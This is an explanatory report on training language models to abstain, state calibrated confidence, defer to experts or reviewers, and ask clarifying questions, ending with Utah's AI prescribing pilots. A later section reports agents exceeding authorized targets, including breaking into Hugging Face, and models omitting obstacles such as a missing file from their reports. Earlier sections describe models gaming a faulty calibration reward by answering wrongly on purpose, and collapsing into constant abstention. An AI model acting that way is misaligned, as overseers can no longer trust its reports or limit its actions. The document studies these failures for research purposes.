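The first row describes ordinary fine-tuning, which can do substantial harm. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the right answers to CRAG, a collection of factual questions. Without documents to consult, the model's wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 71.1%, and its right answers fell from 40.1% to 28.9%.

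Kang and colleagues found the same mechanism in reinforcement learning, where the model generates replies and receives a reward for each. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. In one run, abstaining also lost 3, so a guess could never do worse than abstaining, and the model guessed more as questions became less familiar. In another run, abstaining scored 0. A guess with probability *p* of being right is then worth 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 60%, and the model increasingly abstained as questions became less familiar.

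The experiments show how a model learns to abstain. But all these test questions came from the same collections as the training questions, so we can't tell from them whether the model would also abstain on a different kind of request.

### Labels based on what the model knows

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, had already turned a similar idea into a training method. The model first answers every training question. The developer then adds "I am sure" after the correct answer if the model's answer matched it, and "I am unsure" if it didn't. Fine-tuning on these examples teaches the model to state whether it is sure after each answer, so a developer can withhold the unsure ones.

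"Unsure" works much like the "none of these" class in older chatbots, but the labels describe one model at one time, so the next model needs new labels.

The labelling rule also includes an implicit threshold for how often the model must be right. Zhang and colleagues let the model try each question once, so a question it gets right half the time has an even chance of either label. Wei and colleagues built their own version of R-Tuning for comparison, which replaced the answer with "I don't know" only if all 256 attempts failed. Training therefore taught the model to answer even a question it had got right only once in 256 attempts.

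A variant of R-Tuning needs no answer key. The model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most varied answers are labeled "unsure". Zhang and colleagues compared the variant with the original on how well the model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. The variant was better in all six comparisons on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, but in only two of six on the MMLU exam questions. Like any method based on agreement, it can't detect consistent mistakes, so a question that the model gets wrong in the same way ten times is labeled "I am sure".

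### Rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstaining

Reinforcement learning can avoid fixed labels because the model learns from its current attempts. But the usual reward counts only right answers, so it encourages guessing, as accuracy benchmarks do.

Wei and colleagues' method, TruthRL, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. By Chow's rule, the model should then answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The training algorithm samples a group of replies to each question and compares their rewards:

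*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes replies with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. Suppose the model answers a question twice, once with "I don't know" and once with an invented fact. If both replies get a reward of −1, neither is better than average and the model learns nothing from them. Under TruthRL they get 0 and −1, so *A* is +1 for abstaining and −1 for the invented fact. If the second reply were correct instead, the rewards would be 0 and +1, and training would discourage abstaining on that question. TruthRL therefore teaches the model to abstain on questions it keeps getting wrong and to answer those it sometimes gets right.

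The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, with retrieved documents in the prompt.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original assistant | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning on right answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| Wei and colleagues' version of R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, −1 for abstaining | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
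| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

TruthRL gave about 4 fewer right answers and 20 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than the version that punished abstaining. On a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer, TruthRL abstained 84.5% of the time.

A developer can move the threshold by changing the reward for abstaining. If that reward is *a*, answering has the higher expected reward when *p*, the probability of a correct answer, is above (1 + *a*)/2. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 therefore set thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%, and the models trained with them abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best choice, but their score also counts an abstention as 0, which favours the model trained with that reward. If an abstention is worth half a point to users, the model trained with 0.5 scores about 52 per 100 questions and the one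 trained with 0 scores about 49.

They also tried giving +1 for abstaining on questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts. This lowered the score from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the drop to the list of failed questions, which was made before training and didn't account for what the model learned afterwards. Labels for supervised fine-tuning can go out of date in the same way.

### Rewards for stating the right confidence

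A reward for abstaining fixes one threshold during training. A reward for calibration leaves the developer free to choose one later. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Their method, called RLCR, uses the reward

*R* = *correct* − (*q* − *correct*)²

where *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one with 90% confidence loses 0.81, and a wrong one with 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

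It might seem that a model could do well by giving wrong answers on purpose and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that it can't. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*²

This is highest when *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². An honest attempt with a 30% chance of being correct therefore scores 0.09 on average, and a deliberate mistake scores 0. Because *p*² increases with *p*, the model also scores best by giving the answer it considers most likely to be correct.

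The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. Tan and colleagues doubled the squared term, which changes the best expected reward to *p*(2*p* − 1). That is negative when *p* is below 50%, so on hard questions a model earns a higher reward by deliberately answering wrongly with zero confidence. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model this way on questions about supplied passages. Its accuracy was 53.0% on the easy questions and 9.6% on the hard ones, compared with 62.7% and 21.0% for a model rewarded only for correctness. Models trained on such faulty rewards sometimes replied "Unknown" with zero confidence, a form of abstention the developer had not asked for.

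Tan and colleagues also prove that well-designed calibration rewards are equivalent to threshold rewards combined over many thresholds. For RLCR, suppose a right answer scores 1 − *t* and a wrong one −*t*, and the model answers whenever *q* is above *t*. Averaging its score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling the result gives exactly RLCR's reward, so the method in effect trains the model for every threshold at once.

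Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that came with several paragraphs of text, from which they had removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. The calibration error was 0.37 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 with RLCR, while accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%). Replies were longer with RLCR, at 249 tokens compared with 92, because the model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty. Leaving out the analysis reduced the length to 113 tokens but raised the error to 0.09.

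### How training can collapse into constant abstention

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found that rewarding abstention can go badly wrong. They give a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and *c* for a fallback, such as abstaining or undoing changes to a file. Under this reward, the model should try a task when its chance of success is above *c*. Standard training maximizes the expected reward, *p*(success) + *c* × *p*(fallback).

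Suppose the reward for falling back, *c*, is 0.4 and the model can solve only 10% of problems at the start. Trying then gives an average reward of only 0.1, so training pushes the model to fall back almost everywhere before it has learned to solve more. After that it rarely tries, so it has few successes to learn from. In a simplified setting with three possible outcomes, the push towards success is *p*(success) × (1 − expected reward). If the model falls back 99.9% of the time and succeeds 0.1% of the time, that push is only 0.0006.

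In one experiment, a small network had to either reach the end of a maze or retreat to a safe square nearby. With a reward of 0.4 for retreating, two standard algorithms soon retreated every time. With 0.1, one of them stopped retreating entirely. Only a narrow range of rewards between these values produced a useful mixture of attempting the maze and retreating.

Their alternative, GracefulRL, maximizes

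(1 − *c*) log *p*(success) + *c* log(1 − *p*(error))

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches 0, so training can't converge on a model that never succeeds. In the example above, the push towards success grows a thousandfold, to about 0.6.

The algorithm samples several attempts at each problem and weights each one. If there are *S* successes and *F* fallbacks, a success gets (1 − *c*)/*S* + *c*/(*S* + *F*), a fallback gets *c*/(*S* + *F*) and an error gets 0, apart from a small smoothing constant. Training makes attempts with above-average weights more likely. For example, if *c* is 0.4 and 16 attempts produce one success, seven fallbacks and eight errors, the success gets 0.65 and each fallback gets 0.05. The average is 0.0625, so training strongly encourages the success and slightly discourages falling back. With the ordinary reward, each fallback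 would earn 0.4 against an average of 0.24, so training would encourage all seven fallbacks.

This protection has a drawback when a model solves a problem in less than a fraction *c* of its attempts and can't improve. Under Chow's rule, the model would always fall back, but GracefulRL's objective is highest when it keeps trying often enough to make errors at a rate of 1 − *c*, or 20% of the time when *c* is 0.8. On problems where no sampled attempt succeeds, only the second half of the objective has any effect, and the model learns to fall back.

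Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems. They varied *c* between 0 and 0.8 and added a matching instruction to each problem, ranging from "always attempt an answer" to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most careful setting reduced the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. A single model could also switch between levels of caution on request, whereas the models in Moon's study, which had no such training, hardly responded to a stated threshold.

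These figures imply that in the careful setting the model solved at most about 18% of the problems and fell back on roughly 73%. At least a third of its answers were wrong, although at *c* = 0.8 answering raises the expected reward only when the chance of success is above 80%. Its average reward was about 0.76 at best, while a program that always fell back would have earned 0.80. At *c* = 0.5, the same behaviour would earn a few hundredths more than constant fallback. Training therefore prevented a great many bad guesses, but the model was still less cautious than it needed to be to maximize its reward.

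Learning to fall back can also improve the main skill. In the game Minesweeper, Arora and colleagues counted clearing the board as success, hitting a mine as an error, and surviving with the board unfinished as a fallback. Training with no credit for surviving gave 67.4% success and 17.0% errors. When surviving earned a credit of *c* = 0.5, success rose to 77.4% and errors fell to 6.0%. They guess that cautious play leaves the model in safer positions, which makes the game easier to finish. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same fallback reward collapsed again and never finished a game.

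### Training a separate judge of answers

Terven and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with training a selector, an add-on that decides which of the model's answers to release and leaves the model itself unchanged. They had Qwen3-14B answer 2,000 trivia questions four times each, graded the 8,000 answers, and trained the selector to predict the grades. They then calibrated it on another 500 questions.

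The table shows results averaged over thresholds *t* of 65% and 85%. A correct answer scores 1 − *t*, a wrong answer −*t* and an abstention 0. Scores are in points per 100 questions. NQ-Open, a set of Google queries, was not used in training.

| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA selective risk | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 | −27.9 |
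| Best of four reinforcement learning versions | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.9 | −2.3 |
| Calibrated P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | +2.4 | −3.1 |
| Selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +4.2 | −1.2 |

The selector did best on both sets. Nearly all of its extra coverage came from the 85% threshold, where it released 20.9% of the 2,000 answers and calibrated P(True) released only two. At 65% the two methods answered about equally often, but the selector's error rate was 16.2%, compared with 23.0% for P(True). P(True) did not improve when Terven and colleagues used the same 8,000 grades only to readjust it, so the selector must have learned something about questions and answers that P(True) does not measure.

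Reinforcement learning worked far better than just telling the model the threshold, but on average no version beat calibrated P(True) on TriviaQA. Three changes to the training method, such as making the penalty depend on the stated threshold, each helped on average. None helped in all three repetitions, so the gains could be due to chance.

They point to one possible reason. If every sampled reply to a question is an answer, raising *t* from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers all the rewards by 0.3. The algorithm uses only the differences between rewards, so the higher penalty has no effect. The model has to abstain in at least one of the sampled replies before it can learn what abstaining is worth. GracefulRL has the same problem, because *c* also cancels out of its weights when there are no fallbacks.

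This result is compatible with the success on AIME. Terven and colleagues trained on 504 questions, a small fraction of what Arora and colleagues used, and switched off the model's extended reasoning. A model working through a maths problem can detect that it is stuck, as when one of Arora and colleagues' models abstained after finding a discrepancy in its derivation. A model that must name a film director in a few words has much less opportunity to detect a problem with its answer.

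For a company with limited resources, the selector is the easier option. Three selectors took under two hours to train in total, compared with almost 24 hours for 12 reinforcement learning runs. But a selector adds a step to every reply and can only block bad answers, whereas training the model itself can also improve its answers.

### Does abstention carry over to new kinds of request?

The evidence for transfer is strongest between sets of factual questions. TruthRL's model was trained only on CRAG, but it also improved on three other collections when it had documents to consult. On HotpotQA, for example, wrong answers fell from 49.0% to 14.9% and right ones rose from 44.6% to 52.3%. On MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps, wrong answers fell from 73.0% to 15.9%, but only 15.0% of answers were right, so with a point lost for each mistake the model scored just below a program that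 always abstains.

The selector had the same problem on NQ-Open. It still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well (AUROC 0.787, compared with 0.852 on TriviaQA), but 45.7% of the answers it released at the 65% threshold were wrong. Part of the shortfall comes from strict grading, which rejects correct answers in unexpected wording. After a partial human check, the score rose from −1.2 to −0.4, too close to zero to tell whether the selector was better or worse than always abstaining.

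RLCR's ranking also transferred better than its calibration to six collections absent from training. Its AUROC there was 0.68, almost the same as the 0.69 on familiar questions, but its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21, which is still much better than the 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning. When the training data was maths, ranking got worse too, with AUROC falling from 0.67 to 0.60 on other subjects. A developer could correct the probabilities with graded examples of the new questions, but would first need to know what those questions are.

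The difference was most extreme when the models moved from facts to mathematics. Wei and colleagues tested their CRAG-trained models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The original assistant solved 83.0% of them. Their version of R-Tuning abstained on 91.3% and solved 2.4%, and almost three quarters of the answers it gave were wrong. TruthRL abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

"I don't know" labels are probably not the only cause of that failure. The model fine-tuned on CRAG's right answers, without those labels, solved only 16.3% of the maths problems. Training on short factual answers seems to have made the model much worse at working through a problem, so the model trained with the labels may have been right to abstain on many of them. Users would still be worse off, because the model could do the maths before fine-tuning.

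Zhang and colleagues gave R-Tuning models questions that rest on false premises or invented concepts. The models refused 87–99% of them, compared with 1–35% for models with ordinary fine-tuning, and the researchers describe refusal as a "meta-skill" that extends to new tasks. This result is hard to interpret because none of the questions had an answer, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The benefit was less consistent on new subject areas in ParaRel, where R-Tuning ranked the answers of the 13-billion-parameter model much better than ordinary fine-tuning did, but those of the 7-billion-parameter model slightly worse.

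Arora and colleagues tested their maths-trained model on AbstentionBench. Its average F1 for abstaining rose from 0.472 at a low level of caution to 0.677 at the highest, above the 0.590 of a standard assistant of the same size. The instruction to be careful clearly had an effect outside mathematics. However, a program that always abstains has an F1 of 0.667 on a set where half of the questions are unanswerable, so the average alone doesn't show how well the model picked out the questions it should abstain from.

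### Teaching principles instead of answers

All of these methods require someone to decide whether an answer is right. Developers can do that for trivia and maths. But if a widow asks an assistant to write to her every evening in her late husband's voice, there is no answer key, so developers can't decide in advance whether a response should score +1, 0 or −1.

OpenAI takes a different approach to such cases in its October 2026 revision of the Model Spec, which now groups its guidance under five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, helping people decide and act for themselves, and showing care. OpenAI says that interpreting specific instructions is no longer enough because its models are becoming more capable and their actions more consequential. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the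 aim is for models to apply human values in unfamiliar situations. The revision drops much of the detailed style guidance and adds advice on using earlier conversations and other context to work out what a person wants.

Under the Spec's honesty principle, models should be truthful about what they know and what they are uncertain about. A model can apply this principle to requests nobody anticipated, which is an advantage over a list of labelled questions. But the model can't use the principle to identify which of its beliefs are wrong. It could be 95% confident in an out-of-date tax limit and state it in good faith. It would still need a reliable confidence signal, which calibration rewards and selectors are meant to provide.

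Writing down a principle also doesn't ensure that a model follows it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story, reports that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. The company is exploring training methods to help models internalize the principles. A fair test would train one model on principles and another with rewards for abstaining, then compare them on kinds of request absent from both models' training.

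Mowshowitz thinks the new Spec is similar in practice to the old one. He says many of its new examples have "overdetermined answers" and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. A useful example for teaching abstention would put the values in conflict. For instance, a parent might ask how much ibuprofen to give a two-year-old when the model is 85% sure of the dose. Honesty requires the model to mention its doubt. Minimizing harm might mean withholding the dose, but care might mean giving it, because the child has a fever and the pharmacy is closed.

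## When should an assistant ask, defer or escalate instead of abstaining?

An assistant should ask a question or pass a request on when that has a better expected outcome than answering or abstaining. Low confidence alone isn't enough reason to do either, because whoever takes over may be even more likely to get it wrong, reviewers have limited time, and users don't always have the missing information.

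### Comparing the model with the expert

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced a method called learning to defer. A model either decides a case itself or passes it to an expert, and training minimizes the loss of the two together:

*L* = −Σᵢ [(1 − *sᵢ*) log *Pₘ*(*yᵢ*) + *sᵢ* log *Pₑ*(*yᵢ*)]

Here *sᵢ* is 1 if the model defers case *i* to the expert and 0 if it decides the case itself. *Pₘ*(*yᵢ*) and *Pₑ*(*yᵢ*) are the probabilities that the model and the expert assign to the right answer. If the model assigns it 0.6 and the expert 0.9, the loss is 0.51 when the model decides and 0.11 when it defers. If the expert assigns it only 0.5, the loss from deferring is 0.69, so the model should decide the case itself even though it is uncertain.

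Madras and colleagues prove that deferring to an expert is equivalent to ordinary abstention, as in Chow's rule, if the expert's loss is the same on every case, because that loss then acts as a fixed penalty. But real experts are better at some cases than others. In their example, a model that screens for melanoma is poor at spotting the kind without pigment. A system that deferred based only on the model's confidence would send those cases to a doctor, who might be even worse at them.

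The researchers tested the method with simulated experts, using health insurance records and records of American criminal defendants, where the task was to predict who would reoffend. In one test, they made the expert unreliable on younger defendants by reversing 30% of its decisions about them. The expert was then less accurate overall than the model, but the best combination of the two did better than either alone. The model had learned to refer more of the older defendants to the expert and fewer of the younger ones.

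The size of that gain is a poor guide to real courts, because the simulated expert also knew whether a defendant had gone on to commit a violent crime. No judge could know this, and it gives away the answer for defendants who had.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive a simple rule for when all mistakes cost the same. The best system defers when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. To learn this rule, they add a "defer" output to the classifier, much like a chatbot's "none of these" class, and minimize

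−log *p*(*y*) − *m* log *p*(defer)

where *m* is 1 if the expert got the training example right and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards the right answer on every example. The second rewards deferring, but only where the expert was right. Suppose the model's best answer has a 70% chance of being right and the expert has a 98% chance. The loss is then lowest when the model gives its answer a probability of 0.7/1.98, or 0.35, and "defer" 0.98/1.98, or 0.49, so it defers.

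A developer could also train two separate models, one to answer and one to predict whether the expert will be right, and defer to the expert when the second model is more confident than the first. Mozannar and Sontag compared the two approaches on small photographs in ten classes. Their "expert" picked a label at random from the 50 or so that people had given each photograph.

| System | Overall accuracy | Share decided by the model | Model's accuracy on that share |
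|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 95.2% | 0% | – |
| Two separate models | 95.1% | 79.5% | 96.1% |
| Trained together | 96.3% | 51.7% | 99.2% |

The jointly trained system was the most accurate, but it sent almost half of the photographs to the expert. Its loss counted mistakes but not the expert's time. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives a more general penalty for deferring, *α* × (1 if the expert is wrong, otherwise 0) + *β*, where *β* is the penalty for each consultation. If a mistake adds 100 to the loss and a consultation adds 8, the average loss per photograph is about 7.6 for the jointly trained system and 6.6 for the two separate models. The separate models are therefore the better choice, despite being less accurate, unless the consultation penalty is below about 4.3. A system trained with that penalty in its loss might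 do better than both.

*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes extensions to several experts, each with its own costs. An expert can also be a larger language model to which a chatbot routes doubtful messages.

### Choosing between four responses

Suppose a customer asks whether they can deduct their home office, and the assistant is 70% confident in its best answer. Most of the uncertainty is about whether the customer is self-employed. A wrong answer loses 100 points and abstaining loses 20. Sending the question to a human reviewer loses 8, and the reviewer is wrong 2% of the time. Asking a clarifying question loses 3, for the customer's time, and raises the assistant's confidence to 95%.

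| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Answer now | 30% × 100 = 30 |
| Abstain | 20 |
| Send to the reviewer | 8 + 2% × 100 = 10 |
| Ask, then answer | 3 + 5% × 100 = 8 |

Asking is narrowly the best choice here. A second question would be worthwhile only if it reduced the remaining doubt from five percentage points to less than two.

Now suppose the assistant is unsure whether the tax rules changed this year. The customer is unlikely to know, so asking and then answering costs 33, and the assistant should send the request to the reviewer. If no reviewer is free, the assistant should abstain, because abstaining costs 20 and answering costs 30.

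The confidence an assistant needs before it answers also depends on whether a reviewer is available. Answering is better than deferring to a reviewer only above 90% confidence, but when no reviewer is available and the alternative is abstaining, the threshold drops to 80%. An assistant that is 85% confident should therefore defer during office hours, when a reviewer is available, and answer at night, when none is.

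An assistant can't be sure that a question will help. Let *q* be the probability that it does, and suppose the assistant defers to the reviewer if the question doesn't help. The expected loss from asking is then 3 + 5*q* + 10(1 − *q*), which is less than the loss of 10 from deferring immediately only if *q* is above 60%. If there is no reviewer, the assistant has to abstain after an unhelpful reply, so the expected loss from asking is 3 + 5*q* + 20(1 − *q*). This is less than the loss of 20 from abstaining immediately whenever *q* is above 20%. An assistant should therefore ask more readily when reviewers are busy.

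### Busy reviewers and ignored warnings

Reviewers are often busy, partly because detectors raise many false alarms. A person would need about 56 hours to review the 670 requests that the detector flagged in the earlier example, at five minutes per request.

If reviewers can't keep up, the assistant should send them the requests where review saves the most points. With the point values above, review saves 2 points on a request at 88% confidence, because answering would lose 12 on average. It saves 10 points on any request at 80% or below, because the assistant could abstain and lose only 20. Below 80%, confidence therefore doesn't help decide which requests should go first, and it makes more sense to pick those that the reviewer is especially good at. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method for controlling how a system distributes work among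 experts.

Delay also harms the customer, and if that harm exceeds 10 points, an immediate "I don't know" is better than waiting in the queue.

Some reviewers approve drafts without checking them properly. In the home-office example, 30% of the assistant's drafts are wrong, so a reviewer who lets mistakes through on 2% of requests misses one wrong draft in 15. If the reviewer missed half of them, 15% of the replies would be wrong and review would cost 23, more than abstaining. A company can measure how often a reviewer misses mistakes by putting drafts with known mistakes into the queue and counting how many the reviewer approves. The approval rate alone is misleading, because a careless reviewer makes the assistant look more accurate.

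Learning to defer can account for a weak reviewer if the training data includes the reviewer's past mistakes. But the methods above treat the reviewer's accuracy on a given kind of case as fixed, and a reviewer who was careful with 20 cases a day may be less careful with 200.

A combined system can also be less fair than either of its parts. Mozannar and Sontag trained a classifier to detect hate speech and offensive language in tweets, and measured how much more often tweets in African-American English were wrongly flagged than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. When a system chose between the two by comparing their confidence, the gap was 0.449, which testing the classifier and the expert separately would not have revealed.

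An assistant can also answer with a warning and leave the checking to the user. Suppose the penalty is 100 points for a wrong answer, 20 for abstaining and 5 for checking, and that checking always catches a mistake. At 70% confidence, the average penalty for an answer with a warning is 5 points if the user checks it and 30 if the user ignores the warning. The warning is better than abstaining as long as fewer than 60% of users ignore it. An assistant that attaches the same warning to every reply probably raises that share, because users can no longer tell from the warning which answers to check.

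### Agents in the middle of a task

An agent, which carries out a task in many steps by running programs or using websites, may not discover a problem until it is halfway through. For example, an assistant preparing this year's tax return might find an improper deduction on last year's. It has to let the customer decide what to do about the deduction, but it can still complete the rest of this year's form as long as it stops before filing.

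Small doubts also add up over a long task. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of being right, about a third of tasks will contain at least one mistake. But if each question loses the agent 3 points, asking about every step would lose it 60, so it has to choose which steps to ask about.

The choice depends heavily on whether the agent can undo the step. Suppose the penalty for asking a question is 3 points. If an agent is 70% sure which folder a file belongs in, and the penalty for having to move it back is 2 points, the expected penalty for guessing is 0.6, so the agent should guess. If it is 95% sure which folder to delete permanently, and the penalty for a mistake is 100 points, the expected penalty for guessing is 5, so the agent should ask if the answer would settle the matter. A single confidence threshold would get at least one of these cases wrong. GracefulRL's fallback of undoing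 changes to a file is also limited to reversible steps, so it wouldn't work for a sent email.

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests whether models use tools at the right times. A tool is a program the model can call, such as a weather service or a database search. The test has 3,652 questions, each with four possible replies: answer directly, call a tool, ask for missing information, or admit being unable to answer. Every question needs live data, a database or some other tool, so a direct answer is always made up.

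The researchers started with questions that a listed tool could answer. They had a language model rewrite each one, either to leave out a detail the tool required or to request something related that the tool could not provide. For example, a model with access only to student records might be asked for a student's grades. These near misses are harder to notice than a weather question put to a customer-service assistant, much as near requests are harder for chatbots. The table shows how often models preferred the right reply. The last column covers questions for which the model had no tools.

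| Model | Right reply | Called a tool that didn't exist |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.1% | 57% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 49.2% | 23% |
| Nvidia's 8B model, usual tool training | 49.1% | 19% |
| The same, fine-tuned on When2Call examples as well | 68.2% | 7.0% |
| The same, with preference training on When2Call examples | 70.0% | 1.2% |

Larger models were not reliably better. The researchers suggest that public training data for tool use contains many examples of calling a tool and few of asking a question or admitting that no tool fits. The models also often called a tool when they should have asked for the missing detail.

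Preference training worked best. It left the 8B model's accuracy at ordinary tool calls almost unchanged (62.5%, up from 62.2%), while fine-tuning lowered it to 57.5%. A 4B model, however, lost about four points with preference training. One language model wrote both the training and the test questions, so some of the gain could come from their shared style. But the 8B model also improved from 36.3% to 78.1% on a separate test in which none of the tools fit the question. These models date from around 2024, and current ones may make far fewer of these mistakes.

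Every question in When2Call needs a tool, so the right reply is the same for every model. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a benchmark in which the right reply depends on what a model can do without tools. Its 2,700 test tasks have three levels of difficulty, which the researchers checked by having models attempt every task without tools. Models mostly solve the easy tasks, sometimes solve the medium ones and almost never solve the hard ones. An agent that always calls the tool therefore wastes effort on the easy tasks, while one that never calls it fails on the hard ones. As in learning to defer, the agent has to weigh its own ability against the alternative, which here is a tool instead of an expert. Researchers will need to reset the difficulty levels as models improve.

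### Obstacles that agents don't report

An agent that can't complete a task within its limits should stop and say so, but some agents exceed the limits. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 found that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. The company later built a test based on an incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test measures whether a model goes beyond its authorized targets when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that, without the safeguards used in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none.

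An agent can also stay within its limits but fail to report what went wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Respecting limits and reporting problems therefore seem to be separate skills.

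Suppose an agent has to summarize a company's sales for the year and can't open the file for March. If it reports the problem, someone can send the file. If it writes the summary from the other 11 months without mentioning the gap, it has in effect decided for the user that March doesn't matter, and the total is wrong without anyone knowing to question it.

OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, much as a system prompt increased abstention on AbstentionBench. A developer who builds a different agent on the same model would probably have to add such instructions too. A missing file, unlike a false belief, usually leaves an error message in the agent's log, so a simple program could compare the log with the final report and flag any failure the report omits.

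### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah's pilot of AI-issued acne prescriptions avoids many of these judgments because fixed rules determine what the AI may prescribe and when a physician checks it. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported the state's approval of the system, made by Nolla Health, on 5 October. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI can only choose from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it doesn't cover children or severe acne.

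This gives the assistant a list of supported tasks, as a narrow chatbot has. The review rules don't depend on the AI's confidence either:

| Stage | Patients | Review by a physician |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Checks every prescription afterwards |
| 3 | Later patients | Checks a sample |

According to the company's account in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians independently review each prescription in the first stage. In the third, a physician checks 10% of each month's prescriptions and every case that involves an escalation or a side effect. ASCO AI in Oncology mentions only one physician in the first stage and describes the later sampling as weekly.

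At the start of a pilot, nobody knows how far to trust the AI when it is 99% sure about a prescription. Approving such prescriptions is therefore useful, even though it would look wasteful in the home-office example, and each review adds a graded example that helps show how reliable the AI's confidence is. Reviewing prescriptions afterwards can't protect the first patient who gets a bad one. That risk is easier to accept for an acne cream, which a patient can stop using, than for a single dose of a dangerous drug.

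To reach the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first target is a fairly good test. If the AI's true agreement rate were only 90%, it would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. The second is weaker, because the true rate of serious events could still be almost 3% even if none occurred in 100 patients. Agreement also depends on how carefully the physicians check, which is a good reason to have two of them work independently.

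The sampling in the third stage is better at measuring common mistakes than at finding rare ones. If the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of them is harmful, a 10% sample has a 10% chance of including it. A physician must also review every side effect, which partly makes up for this if patients report them.

Another Utah pilot sets stricter targets. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation* describes a prescription-renewal AI from a company called Legion. A physician reviews its first 250 requests in advance, and the agreement rate must be above 98%. The next 1,000 are reviewed afterwards, with a target above 99%. The AI must hand a patient to a human clinician immediately if it detects suicidality, signs of mania, severe adverse effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human review. These triggers apply however confident the AI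 is about the renewal, but most of them still rely on it to notice a warning sign, which it is more likely to miss than a patient's request.

Rules like these also require agreement on who has the authority to set them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office can adjust how a rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, but only together with the agency that regulates the industry. The state's medical board objected to an earlier pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) answers the board's concern that the AI would authorize refills independently and promises to involve the board more in vetting and oversight. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements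 but not federal ones. It may be up to the US Food and Drug Administration to decide whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needs its approval.
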